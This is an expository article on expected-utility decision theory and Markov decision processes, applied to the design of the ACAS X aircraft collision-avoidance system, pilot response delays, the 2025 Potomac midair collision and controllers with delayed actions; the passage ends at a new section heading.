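# Normative decision theory for agents that learn, act with delay and meet unmodelled situations

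## Expected utility as a design rule, and what it assumes

Normative decision theory studies how a rational agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. Descriptive theories, by contrast, are attempts by psychologists and economists to predict how people actually choose, and they are wrong if people choose differently. When someone departs from a normative theory, the fault may lie with the person. The central rule of normative theory is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total.

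Engineers have used the expected utility rule to design systems that warn pilots, steer robots and run software agents. In its textbook form, the rule assumes an agent whose actions always work, who decides instantly and who has thought of everything that could happen. Real machines learn new actions, respond late and meet situations that their designers left out of the model. Working out how far the rule still applies to such machines takes both mathematics and evidence from working systems.

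### A single choice

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1954. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972, a revision of the 1954 book) describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage listed the consequences but gave them no utilities, so the numbers below only illustrate the arithmetic.

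| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost: 6 | five-egg omelet: 8 |

The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, and using the saucer has 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, so the cook should take the saucer. At a probability of 0.9 the bowl wins, by 9.0 to 8.8. The switch comes at 0.875.

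Ranking acts by this sum needs justification, since an agent could instead rank them by, say, their worst outcomes. Savage argued for the sum by starting from preferences instead of numbers. He laid down postulates for preferences among acts. The simplest is that they form an ordering, so an agent who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* must also prefer *f* to *h*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states the resulting theorem compactly. If an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts obey the postulates, then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one act to another just when its expected utility is higher. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling every number in the omelet table would leave the ranking of acts the same.

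It is a matter of judgement how binding the postulates are, and Savage did not claim to have an argument against someone who simply prefers to break them. He reported that a circle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of those preferences. He used the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency". *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) recounts that when the economist Maurice Allais confronted Savage with a set of choices on which his answers violated the theory, Savage changed his answers. Other theorists have kept such answers and weakened the postulates.

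For a designer, the larger gap is that consistency is a weak standard, a point made by Binmore and by Steele and Stefánsson in *Beyond Uncertainty*. An agent who is nearly certain that the moon is made of green cheese can satisfy every postulate, provided its other beliefs are consistent with that one. The theorem supports the form of the calculation, but the cook, or the engineer, has to find out by other means whether 0.8 is a sensible probability for that egg.

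### Repeated choice

Most artificial agents make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation they face next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and its value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward under that policy. Designers commonly discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step of delay, which keeps the total finite.

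The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to find the best policy. If V(*s*) is the value of state *s* under the best policy, then

V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*) ].

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The bracket is an expected utility, but the utilities on the right are now values that the equation has to determine.

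Take a pump that is either sound or worn. Running a sound pump earns 10 and leaves it sound or worn at the next step with equal probability. Running a worn pump earns 3 and leaves it worn. Repair costs 4, takes one step and always leaves the pump sound. Let γ be 0.8, and try the policy "run when sound, repair when worn". It gives two equations:

V(sound) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.5 × V(sound) + 0.5 × V(worn)]

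V(worn) = −4 + 0.8 × V(sound)

Substituting the equation for V(worn) into the one for V(sound) gives V(sound) = 8.4 + 0.72 × V(sound), so V(sound) = 30 and V(worn) = 20. Checking the alternative action in each state for one step confirms that no policy does better. Running the worn pump once more gives 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19, less than 20, and repairing a sound pump gives −4 + 0.8 × 30 = 20, less than 30. Both values therefore satisfy Bellman's equation. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would prefer a reward of 3 to one of −4, so it would never repair the pump and would collect a discounted total of 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 from the worn state onwards.

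Savage proposed treating the choice of a whole plan as a single decision, so that "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is one act. A policy is an act of this kind, but there can be too many policies to compare one by one. Two actions in each of twenty states already make over a million. Bellman's equation avoids this enumeration by breaking the problem into one comparison per state, but it needs assumptions that Savage's theory does not. The main ones are that the utility of a whole history is the discounted sum of its step-by-step rewards and that the present state contains everything relevant about the past.

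### The value of looking first

In Savage's example, the cook uses the saucer to learn whether the egg is good before adding it to the bowl, which means some extra washing-up. The value of information is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing, minus any utility lost in learning it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this value is never negative when no utility is lost in learning. Earlier proofs exist. Torsell traces the idea to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Savage alongside Good.

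The proof relies on the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the same sum. An agent that chooses without looking must choose a single act for every result the observation might have had, so its expected utility is the maximum of a sum. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, so its expected utility is a sum of maxima. The two are equal when one act is best whatever the result.

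Suppose the cook can hold the egg up to a lamp, and a shadow appears in 90 per cent of rotten eggs and 10 per cent of good ones. If the prior probability that the egg is good is 0.8, the probability of a shadow is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. After a shadow, the probability that the egg is good falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and the saucer is the best act, with an expected utility of 7.62. After no shadow, it rises to about 0.97, and the bowl is best, at 9.73. The expected utility of looking first is therefore 0.26 × 7.62 + 0.74 × 9.73 = 9.18, compared with 8.6 without the lamp. The cook should use the lamp only if the bother of doing so reduces utility by less than the difference, 0.58. The lamp adds nothing for a cook who starts out 99 per cent sure that the egg is good, because even a shadow leaves the probability at about 0.92, above the 0.875 at which the choice would change.

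Besides zero cost, the theorem requires the agent to update by conditionalisation, which means replacing each probability with the probability given what it has learned. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the other conditions: the states must not depend on what the agent does, the agent must be dynamically consistent (it will later choose as it now plans to), and its prior probabilities must be well behaved over infinite sets of possibilities. Each of these conditions can fail. A lamp hot enough to spoil the egg, for example, would make the state depend on the agent's act. This failure is common in games, where other players may respond to the fact that someone has gathered information, and their response can leave everyone worse off. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Graves extended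 the theorem to evidence the agent is unsure of, as when a cook glimpses something in poor light and is only fairly confident that it was a shadow.

For machines, the condition most often in doubt is that observation requires no resources. A sensor reading may need no money or energy and still take time, during which the situation changes. Savage allowed for this when he wrote that one must look before leaping only "in so far as the looking is not unreasonably time-consuming".

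### How AI took up the rule

The planning systems that dominated artificial intelligence until about the mid-1980s did not use expected utility. They descended from STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced in 1971. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true, and searched for a sequence of actions that led from the initial situation to the goal. *Planning and decision theory* (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990) describes the limits of these planners. Only the planner's own actions could change its world, and it needed complete information about the relevant facts and had to predict every effect with certainty. It evaluated a plan only by whether it reached the goal, so it could not rank one successful plan above another.

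Some researchers had been trying the alternative since the 1970s. In 1974, Yoram Yakimovsky and Jerome Feldman applied Bayesian decision theory to dividing an image into meaningful regions. Three years later, Feldman and R. F. Sproull's *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* applied it to planning, using a standard puzzle in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb it to reach them. Eating added 200 to a plan's utility, while climbing subtracted 20, consuming the fruit subtracted 5, and walking subtracted 1 per unit of distance. With four boxes in the room, a STRIPS-style planner would find four equally successful plans, but comparing their utilities identified the best one. Feldman and Sproull then supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse, and gave each box a 0.8 probability of being wooden. The planner could now weigh distance against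 reliability, and a box in a worse position became the better choice once its probability of being wooden exceeded the other box's by 0.11. They used the same calculation to determine whether a box was worth testing and how much planning was worth doing.

Medical expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's advice) developed similarly. MYCIN, a 1970s program for infectious diseases, used rules. Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, was a 1980s effort to base such advice on probability and decision theory. In the 1990s the MDP became a common framework for planning under uncertainty and for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy from the rewards it receives.

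Schut and Wooldridge (2002) objected to using decision theory as a design rule in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*. They wrote that it had succeeded as a way to analyse formal models of decisions, but "it was never intended for implementation". On their account, the classical theory assumes unlimited time, unlimited computing power and access to all the relevant information, and straightforward attempts to program it produce searches too slow for real-time use. The theory defines what an agent should decide, but not how the agent should reach that decision.

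The objection is strong against a program that tries to work everything out at the moment of choice, but weaker against an MDP, which a designer can solve beforehand and store as a table. The pump's whole policy is two lines long. Other methods also face the problem of time. Schut and Wooldridge themselves mention that when a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not give a decision sooner, though a physician often has to act on early signs of bacterial growth. Expected utility at least offers a way to weigh the wait against the risk. Good later proposed that the utility the agent maximises should account for the time and effort of deliberation, and researchers on bounded optimality look for the best program that a given machine can run rather than the best act for an unlimited reasoner.

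### Small worlds

Savage set narrower limits on his own theory than many later writers did. Taken to its extreme, the principle "look before you leap" would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of life, in light of every unknown state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is beyond human powers, even for planning a picnic or playing chess. People instead isolate a problem simple enough to survey, which he called a small world, and apply the theory there. He could not give rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. He also warned that the consequences in a small world are never as definite as they look. A convertible's value to its buyer, for example, depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether an illness in the family leaves him short of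 money, even though buying it looks like choosing a sure thing.

Binmore complains that modern Bayesians have dropped the restriction to small worlds and treat the theory as the rational way to make every decision. He likens them to flat-earthers who cannot see that Euclid's geometry fails on a round earth. He may make Savage's caution sound too much like a prohibition, since Savage thought a larger world did no harm in principle and analysed small worlds by reference to it. The difference matters little to an engineer, because every model that fits in a computer is a small world that somebody chose.

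A designer who writes down a textbook MDP chooses such a world and usually assumes that the agent has a fixed list of actions it can perform, that no time passes between choice and effect, and that the list of states is complete.

The best policy for the pump depends on the list of actions, in which repair always works. If repair succeeds only half the time, the policy of repairing a worn pump is worth 8 from the worn state instead of 20, while running the worn pump is still worth 15. The designer can account for this in Bellman's equation by changing the probability of success from 1 to 0.5, but someone has to know that probability, and it must stay constant. When a robot is learning to make repairs, the probability changes with practice, and a repair it has not yet learned is not on the list at all. The philosopher John Pollock raised a related difficulty, that an agent may decide on an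 act and fail to perform it.

Savage wrote that his theory "makes no formal reference to time", and its agent makes all its decisions at once. An MDP has steps, but the state doesn't change between observation and action. Suppose repair orders reach the pump one step late, and the agent sees a worn pump and orders a repair. At the next step the pump is still worn, because the repair has only just begun, so the same policy orders another. The second repair arrives when the pump is sound, and costs 4 plus the earnings lost from a step in which the pump could have worked. With this delay, the agent must keep track of the orders already on their way as well as the pump's condition.

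An incomplete set of states is harder to repair, because the designer cannot look up what is missing. Savage's remedy for ignorance was to divide the states further. A cook unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet has four states to consider instead of two, and the theory still applies. He also noted that a small world should be formed by merging states of a larger one, not by ignoring some of them. Both remedies require somebody to be able to name the possibility. Unawareness means having no representation of a state, an action or an outcome, which differs from giving it a low probability. Standard theory has no rule for awareness growth, when the missing possibility comes to mind. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate unawareness with a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. Her table has two states, one for whether the moth eats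 the cactus and one for whether it does not. She can correctly compute the expected utilities of releasing and not releasing it, but her table has no state in which the moth eats the native plants and becomes a pest itself.

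## Aircraft collision avoidance: choosing advice that a pilot may follow late or not at all

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS is not connected to the controls, so a pilot may follow its advice promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The designers of its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), modelled this uncertainty in an MDP and had a computer derive the advice by minimising expected cost, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility when utility is defined as negative cost.

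### From hand-written rules to a computed table

TCAS projects the present motion of both aircraft forward in straight lines. It calculates the time left by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed, so two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds. If that time falls below a threshold and the aircraft are also likely to be too close in altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb". Because aircraft also turn, level off and speed up, engineers spent decades adding rules for cases where the straight-line projection is wrong.

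By 2010 the rules had become hard to maintain. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that nobody could say any longer why some of the rules existed, and that a recent correction to one part of the logic had caused unexpected problems in other parts. The latest revision of TCAS, version 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

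Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed replacing rules written by engineers with a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a penalty for each thing that can go wrong. A computer would then find the best advice for every situation. They also foresaw a difficulty with certification, because an engineer might not be able to judge the resulting logic line by line. Regulators would therefore need confidence in the method that produced it, as well as the usual simulations and flight tests.

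### States, advisories and costs

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a simple early version of the system, in which one aircraft carries the system and an intruder does not. The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

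Seven variables describe the state. Three are vertical: the intruder's relative altitude and each aircraft's climb rate. Three are horizontal: the distance, relative speed and direction of approach. The seventh records which advisory is on display and how the pilot is responding to it, so that the state includes advice that has not yet taken effect.

The system can issue no advisory, or it can advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. After issuing an advisory, it can continue, end or reverse it, or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. It can later weaken a strengthened advisory.

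| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversal of an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening of an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

Given the ratio of the first two costs, the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near collision. The tiny negative cost in the last row is a reward for ending alerts once the danger has passed.

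The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet horizontally. If they are then within 100 feet vertically the cost is 1, and otherwise it is 0. From there the computer steps back one second at a time with Bellman's equation, which now has costs in place of rewards and a countdown in place of discounting:

J*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min over *a′* of J*ₖ*₋₁(*s′*, *a′*),

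where J*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) is the expected cost of advisory *a* in state *s* with *k* seconds left until the aircraft meet horizontally, and C(*s*, *a*) is its immediate cost.

The simplest version of the problem has about 472,000 vertical states, which include the pilot's response, and about 730,000 horizontal ones, so solving it directly would mean handling about 345 billion combinations. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer avoided this because the advisories affect only vertical motion. They computed one table of costs for each number of seconds remaining, up to 39, and a separate table giving the probability of each number of seconds for every horizontal state. On a single processor core, the probability table took 100 seconds to compute, and the cost tables took 2.5 minutes for the simplest model of the pilot and 11.5 minutes for a more detailed one.

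In flight, the system only has to look up costs in tables and average them. Each second, it weights the costs by the probability of each possible time remaining and picks the advisory with the lowest average. In one simulated encounter, 19 seconds after the start, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.055 for a climb and 0.046 for silence, so the system advised a descent. The 0.044 includes 0.01 for the alert itself, so advising a descent reduced the remaining expected cost by about 0.012, slightly more than the alert added. A second earlier, silence had the lowest expected cost because the system could still alert later with better information.

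### A pilot who may respond late

Earlier versions of the model assumed a pilot who responds to every advisory on schedule. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced this pilot with one who responds after a random delay. When the first advisory appears, the pilot begins to obey at once with probability 1/6, and otherwise has the same chance of starting in each following second. The average delay is 5 seconds. For a later advisory, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is 3 seconds.

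A fixed delay of 5 seconds and a random delay that averages 5 seconds lead to different advice, because the fixed delay leaves out the slow responses that cause collisions. Suppose an aircraft will escape only if its pilot starts to maneuver within 10 seconds. With the fixed delay, the risk is zero. With the random delay, the probability that the pilot has still not responded after 10 seconds is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16. Alerting 5 seconds earlier would reduce that risk to (5/6)^15, or about 0.06, a gain worth roughly ten times the penalty for an alert. Under the fixed model, the earlier alert has no benefit.

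The model also has to specify what a pilot does when the advice changes, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two versions. In the simpler one, a pilot who is already descending and receives a new instruction follows it at once with probability 1/4 and otherwise stops following any advice. In the more detailed version, a pilot who does not switch carries on with the old manoeuvre. The best policy for the simpler version never strengthens a descent in the situations they plotted, because a new instruction would probably interrupt a descent already under way. The best policy for the more detailed version does strengthen descents, since at worst the pilot continues descending as before. It also reverses advisories in a wider range of situations, to leave time for a pilot who keeps going the wrong way.

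The system cannot see whether the pilot has decided to obey. It can only observe the aircraft's climb rate, which also varies by chance. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible response and updates these with Bayes' rule every second. In the simulated encounter, the pilot began to obey the strengthened advisory 3 seconds after it appeared, and 10 seconds later the system gave a probability of 0.95 that he was doing so. To choose an advisory, it averages the expected costs over the possible responses:

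choose the *a* that minimises Σ *b*(*s*) × J(*s*, *a*),

where *b*(*s*) is the probability that the true state is *s*. This is an approximation. The tables were computed as if the pilot's response were always known, so the formula places no value on an advisory that would help to reveal whether the pilot is listening.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested three versions of the computed logic and TCAS 7.1 on half a million simulated encounters, drawn from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar recordings. They ran each system with a punctual pilot and with each of the two random ones. The results below are near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

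| System | Punctual pilot | Random pilot, simpler | Random pilot, more detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a punctual pilot | 5.78 | 14.0 | 9.31 |
| Built for the simpler random pilot | 5.86 | 7.19 | 6.45 |
| Built for the more detailed random pilot | 7.28 | 7.86 | 6.73 |
| TCAS 7.1 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The logic built for a punctual pilot had 2.4 times as many near collisions with the simpler kind of random pilot. With a punctual pilot, the two logics did about equally well. Their results, 5.78 and 5.86, differed by far less than the standard error, which averaged about 10 per cent of each estimate. The logic built for the random pilot was more robust but alerted slightly more often, in 12.9 per cent of encounters instead of 11.5. TCAS alerted in 47.5 per cent.

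These figures are good evidence that a wrong model of the pilot can undo much of the benefit of optimisation, but weaker evidence about real cockpits. The probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4 were chosen to give average delays of 5 and 3 seconds, not fitted to records of individual pilots. The simulated pilots differed in when they responded but not in how hard they pulled, although radar data show that real pilots vary in both. The random delay also has no memory, so a pilot who has ignored an advisory for 20 seconds is as likely to obey in the next second as one who has just heard it. This does not describe a pilot who can see the other aircraft and has decided to disregard the advice.

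### Choosing to try

The pilot's delay is an instance of a general problem that philosophers have raised about expected utility. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argued that maximising expected utility gives sensible results only for actions that the agent is certain to be able to perform, an assumption he called "action omnipotence". Suppose someone would enjoy the cinema more than staying at home, but can only get there by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the cinema averages over what happens if the person goes, so it leaves out the chance of a strike, which plainly matters to the choice.

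The usual fix is to redefine the option as "try to go to the cinema" and count being stranded as one of its outcomes. Pollock accepted this as a partial answer. If moving a paralysed right finger would earn $100 and moving a healthy left one $10, it makes sense to try the right finger when the chance of success exceeds 0.1. But an agent cannot always try. Someone who has just watched a wooden block burn to ash cannot try to paint it red. An agent also decides before it acts, so it may lose the means of trying in between. Pollock concluded that no action, including trying, is certain to be available.

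He therefore proposed a measure that allows for both kinds of failure:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)].

The subtraction is needed because the agent would receive some of the value anyway. In Pollock's example, an agent gets $10 whatever happens. Option A adds $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance of being able to try it, and option B adds $1 for certain. Multiplying the whole payoff by the chance of being able to try the option gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly ranks B first. Multiplying only the extra money by that chance gives $5 for A and $1 for B. Pollock proved that ranking actions by his measure is the same as ranking conditional policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their ordinary expected value.

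ACAS X meets the first half of this objection. It evaluates the option of displaying "descend", and the expected cost averages over pilots who descend at once, late or never. Pollock also insisted that the costs of an attempt count even when it fails, as when someone strains a muscle on a boulder that will not move. ACAS X includes such costs by assigning 0.01 to an alert whether or not the pilot obeys.

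The second half requires more of the designer. TCAS suppresses resolution advisories near the ground, so as an aircraft descends towards the cut-off height, the system may soon be unable to strengthen or reverse an advisory it has already given. This makes a plan to advise now and correct later less valuable. The 2011 model cannot represent this because it records the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, but not the height of either above the ground. Adding that height to the state would solve the problem within Bellman's equation, because an MDP policy is already a set of conditional instructions, and whether an advisory is available can be one of the conditions. Pollock's objection therefore affects what the model should include, but does not undermine the rule of maximising expected utility.

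### Who sets the costs

The 2011 experiments used a few round numbers for the costs, with no derivation. For the version intended for airliners, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, spent fifteen months adjusting the costs. Holland and colleagues describe how the team computed a table, ran it on simulated and recorded encounters, listed the behaviour it disliked, changed the costs and computed the table again. The team went through nine versions. It measured safety on millions of encounters generated from the US radar model, and nuisance by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters involving TCAS around 21 busy terminal areas.

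The first version was safer than TCAS but reversed its advice unacceptably often, nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds, which would have bombarded the crew with contradictory instructions, and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised climb rates. The later versions replaced many orders to climb or descend with milder advice to level off, which pilots were often about to do anyway.

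By the ninth version, ACAS X did better than TCAS on most measures. The chance of a near mid-air collision, as a fraction of the chance with no system, fell from 3.60 per cent to 1.48 per cent. Orders to climb or descend fell by 28 per cent, and advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude by 53 per cent. Holland and colleagues report that total alerts fell by 50 per cent in one place and 59 per cent in another, and that reversals fell by 68 or 65 per cent. Strengthened advisories rose by 6 per cent because the system now tended to start with mild advice and strengthen it if necessary. The simulated pilot in these comparisons followed a standard response model, and the team left tests with more varied pilots for later.

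In Savage's theory, utilities represent preferences that the agent already has. Here the engineers started with provisional utilities, looked at the choices that followed and revised the numbers until experts found the choices acceptable. This is legitimate, and it resembles Savage's own practice of correcting himself when his preferences clashed. But an advisory's low expected cost is then not independent evidence that the advisory is good. Much of the support for it comes from the experts' judgement of the behaviour, which the costs partly record.

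The infinite cost is the clearest example of this. Taken literally, it means that no risk of collision, however high, could justify reversing an advisory a second time. Probably no one on the team held that preference about every possible encounter. The infinite cost works as a hand-written rule inside an optimised system, and TCAS has a similar limit on reversals prompted by the geometry of an encounter.

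The model assumes that a pilot responds with the same probabilities however many unnecessary alerts the system gave on earlier flights. Real pilots' trust depends on that history, and more than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts in US terminal areas occurred during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were properly separated by 500 feet under visual rules. A designer who raises the penalty for alerting may therefore be protecting the response probability on a later flight, even though the MDP covers only one encounter at a time.

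### Standards without aircraft, and the Washington collision

ACAS X has variants for airliners (Xa), special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways (Xo), drones (Xu) and helicopters (Xr). Engineers completed the performance standards for Xa in 2018, but no Xa system was in service as of January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that they could not certify for European airspace. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to change.

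The expected safety benefit has also fallen. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and cut alerts by 65 per cent, whereas the 2013 comparison put the reduction in collision risk at 59 per cent. The drop from 59 to 20 per cent does not show that the system got worse, because the figures come from different versions of it and different sets of encounters. It does show how much such estimates depend on the encounters used.

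On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident in part to failures of airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. Only the jet had TCAS. Nineteen seconds before the collision, its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", a traffic advisory that alerts pilots to look for another aircraft. Under the airline's manual, pilots were not to manoeuvre on this alert alone. No instruction to climb or descend (a resolution advisory) followed, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet during a descent. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) concluded that TCAS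 had worked as designed.

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have changed that. In simulations of the accident, Xa gave the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, as Wagner reported, but it gave no resolution advisory because it has the same cut-off heights. The cut-offs are a separate rule that overrides the advice in the table, however well the table is optimised. They date from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground set off alerts in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders can indicate that an aircraft is on the ground, yet nobody adjusted the heights.

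Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident for the NTSB with different combinations of equipment and cut-offs. It ran each combination at least 100 times, varying the errors in the tracking data. The measure was again the risk of a near mid-air collision, and about a tenth of such encounters end in an actual collision.

| Change simulated | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
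| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS unchanged on the jet | more than 50% |

All three results assume that the pilots ignored traffic advisories and, like the punctual pilot, obeyed every resolution advisory exactly 5 seconds after it appeared, or 3 seconds for a follow-on. The jet's captain was turning towards the runway at about 450 feet when the traffic advisory sounded, a stage of the approach that the NTSB found visually demanding. Pilots train to obey resolution advisories immediately, so 5 seconds may be a fair estimate, but the simulations do not show how much the benefit shrinks if pilots take 8 seconds.

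In a February letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring the appropriate variant of ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofitting it to existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. It asked the FAA to study whether Xa's cut-off heights could be lowered safely and, if so, to require the change. It also wanted Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports once the standard is published. The ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, took up some of these points. As introduced, it would have had the FAA evaluate lower cut-offs and a rulemaking committee consider the results. The NTSB judged this to be less than it had asked for and told the responsible congressional committees that it could not support the bill in that form.

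## Controllers whose commands take effect late

The state in ACAS X includes the advisory already on display, because a pilot may take several seconds to act on it. Delays also occur in controllers with no human in the loop. A camera takes time to deliver an image, a computer to choose a command, a network to carry it and a motor to respond. The machine keeps moving during all of these delays. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, warns that even a small delay can make a stable system unstable, yet most reinforcement learning algorithms assume no delay.

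A designer can add the delays in observation, computation and action together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that only the total matters for the decision, so the same theory covers all three kinds of delay.

### Why the last observation is not enough

In the earlier pump example, orders arrive one step late. A worn pump needs a repair order if no repair is pending and an order to run if one is. It looks the same in both cases, so a policy that assigns one order to each observed state cannot be the best one. The last observed state is no longer Markov, because what happens next also depends on earlier orders.

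The remedy is for the state to include the commands that have not yet taken effect. *Closed-loop control with delayed information* (Altman and Nain, 1992) studies systems such as high-speed data networks, where information about the system's state takes time to reach the controller. It enlarges the state to include the last known state and every decision made while that information was in transit.

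To build this augmented state for a delay of *d* steps, let *s* be the last observed state and let *a*₁, …, *a_d* be the actions chosen since then whose effects the agent has not yet seen, oldest first. The new state is the whole list (*s*, *a*₁, …, *a_d*). At each step the oldest action, *a*₁, acts on *s* and earns the reward R(*s*, *a*₁). It produces a next state *s′* with the ordinary probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁). The agent then deletes *a*₁ from the list, moves the other actions up one place and adds its new choice, *a*, at the end. Bellman's equation becomes

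V(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a_d*) = R(*s*, *a*₁) + γ × max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁) × V(*s′*, *a*₂, …, *a_d*, *a*).

The list needs nothing older than *s*, because the original process was Markov. The enlarged process is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any method that solves MDPs will solve it. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved this for late observations, late actions and late costs, with separate results for constant and random delays. The resulting MDP differs from one without delays only in the size of its state space. Their argument relies on the fact that a cost can be counted at a different step from the one that caused it, provided the discounting is corrected. A policy that is optimal in the enlarged problem is also optimal in the delayed one, and has the same value there.

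For the pump, the equation has four augmented states, and its solution is to order a repair only when the pump is worn and no repair is pending. Starting from a sound pump with an order to run already pending, this policy is worth 28.8, compared with 30 when there is no delay. The old policy of ordering a repair whenever the pump looks worn is worth only 22.5, because it orders every repair twice. A controller that cannot remember its orders would do better never to repair the pump, which is worth 26.7. Tracking pending orders thus recovers 6.3 of the 7.5 that the old policy lost, and no policy can recover the remaining 1.2.

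### What delay costs the best possible agent

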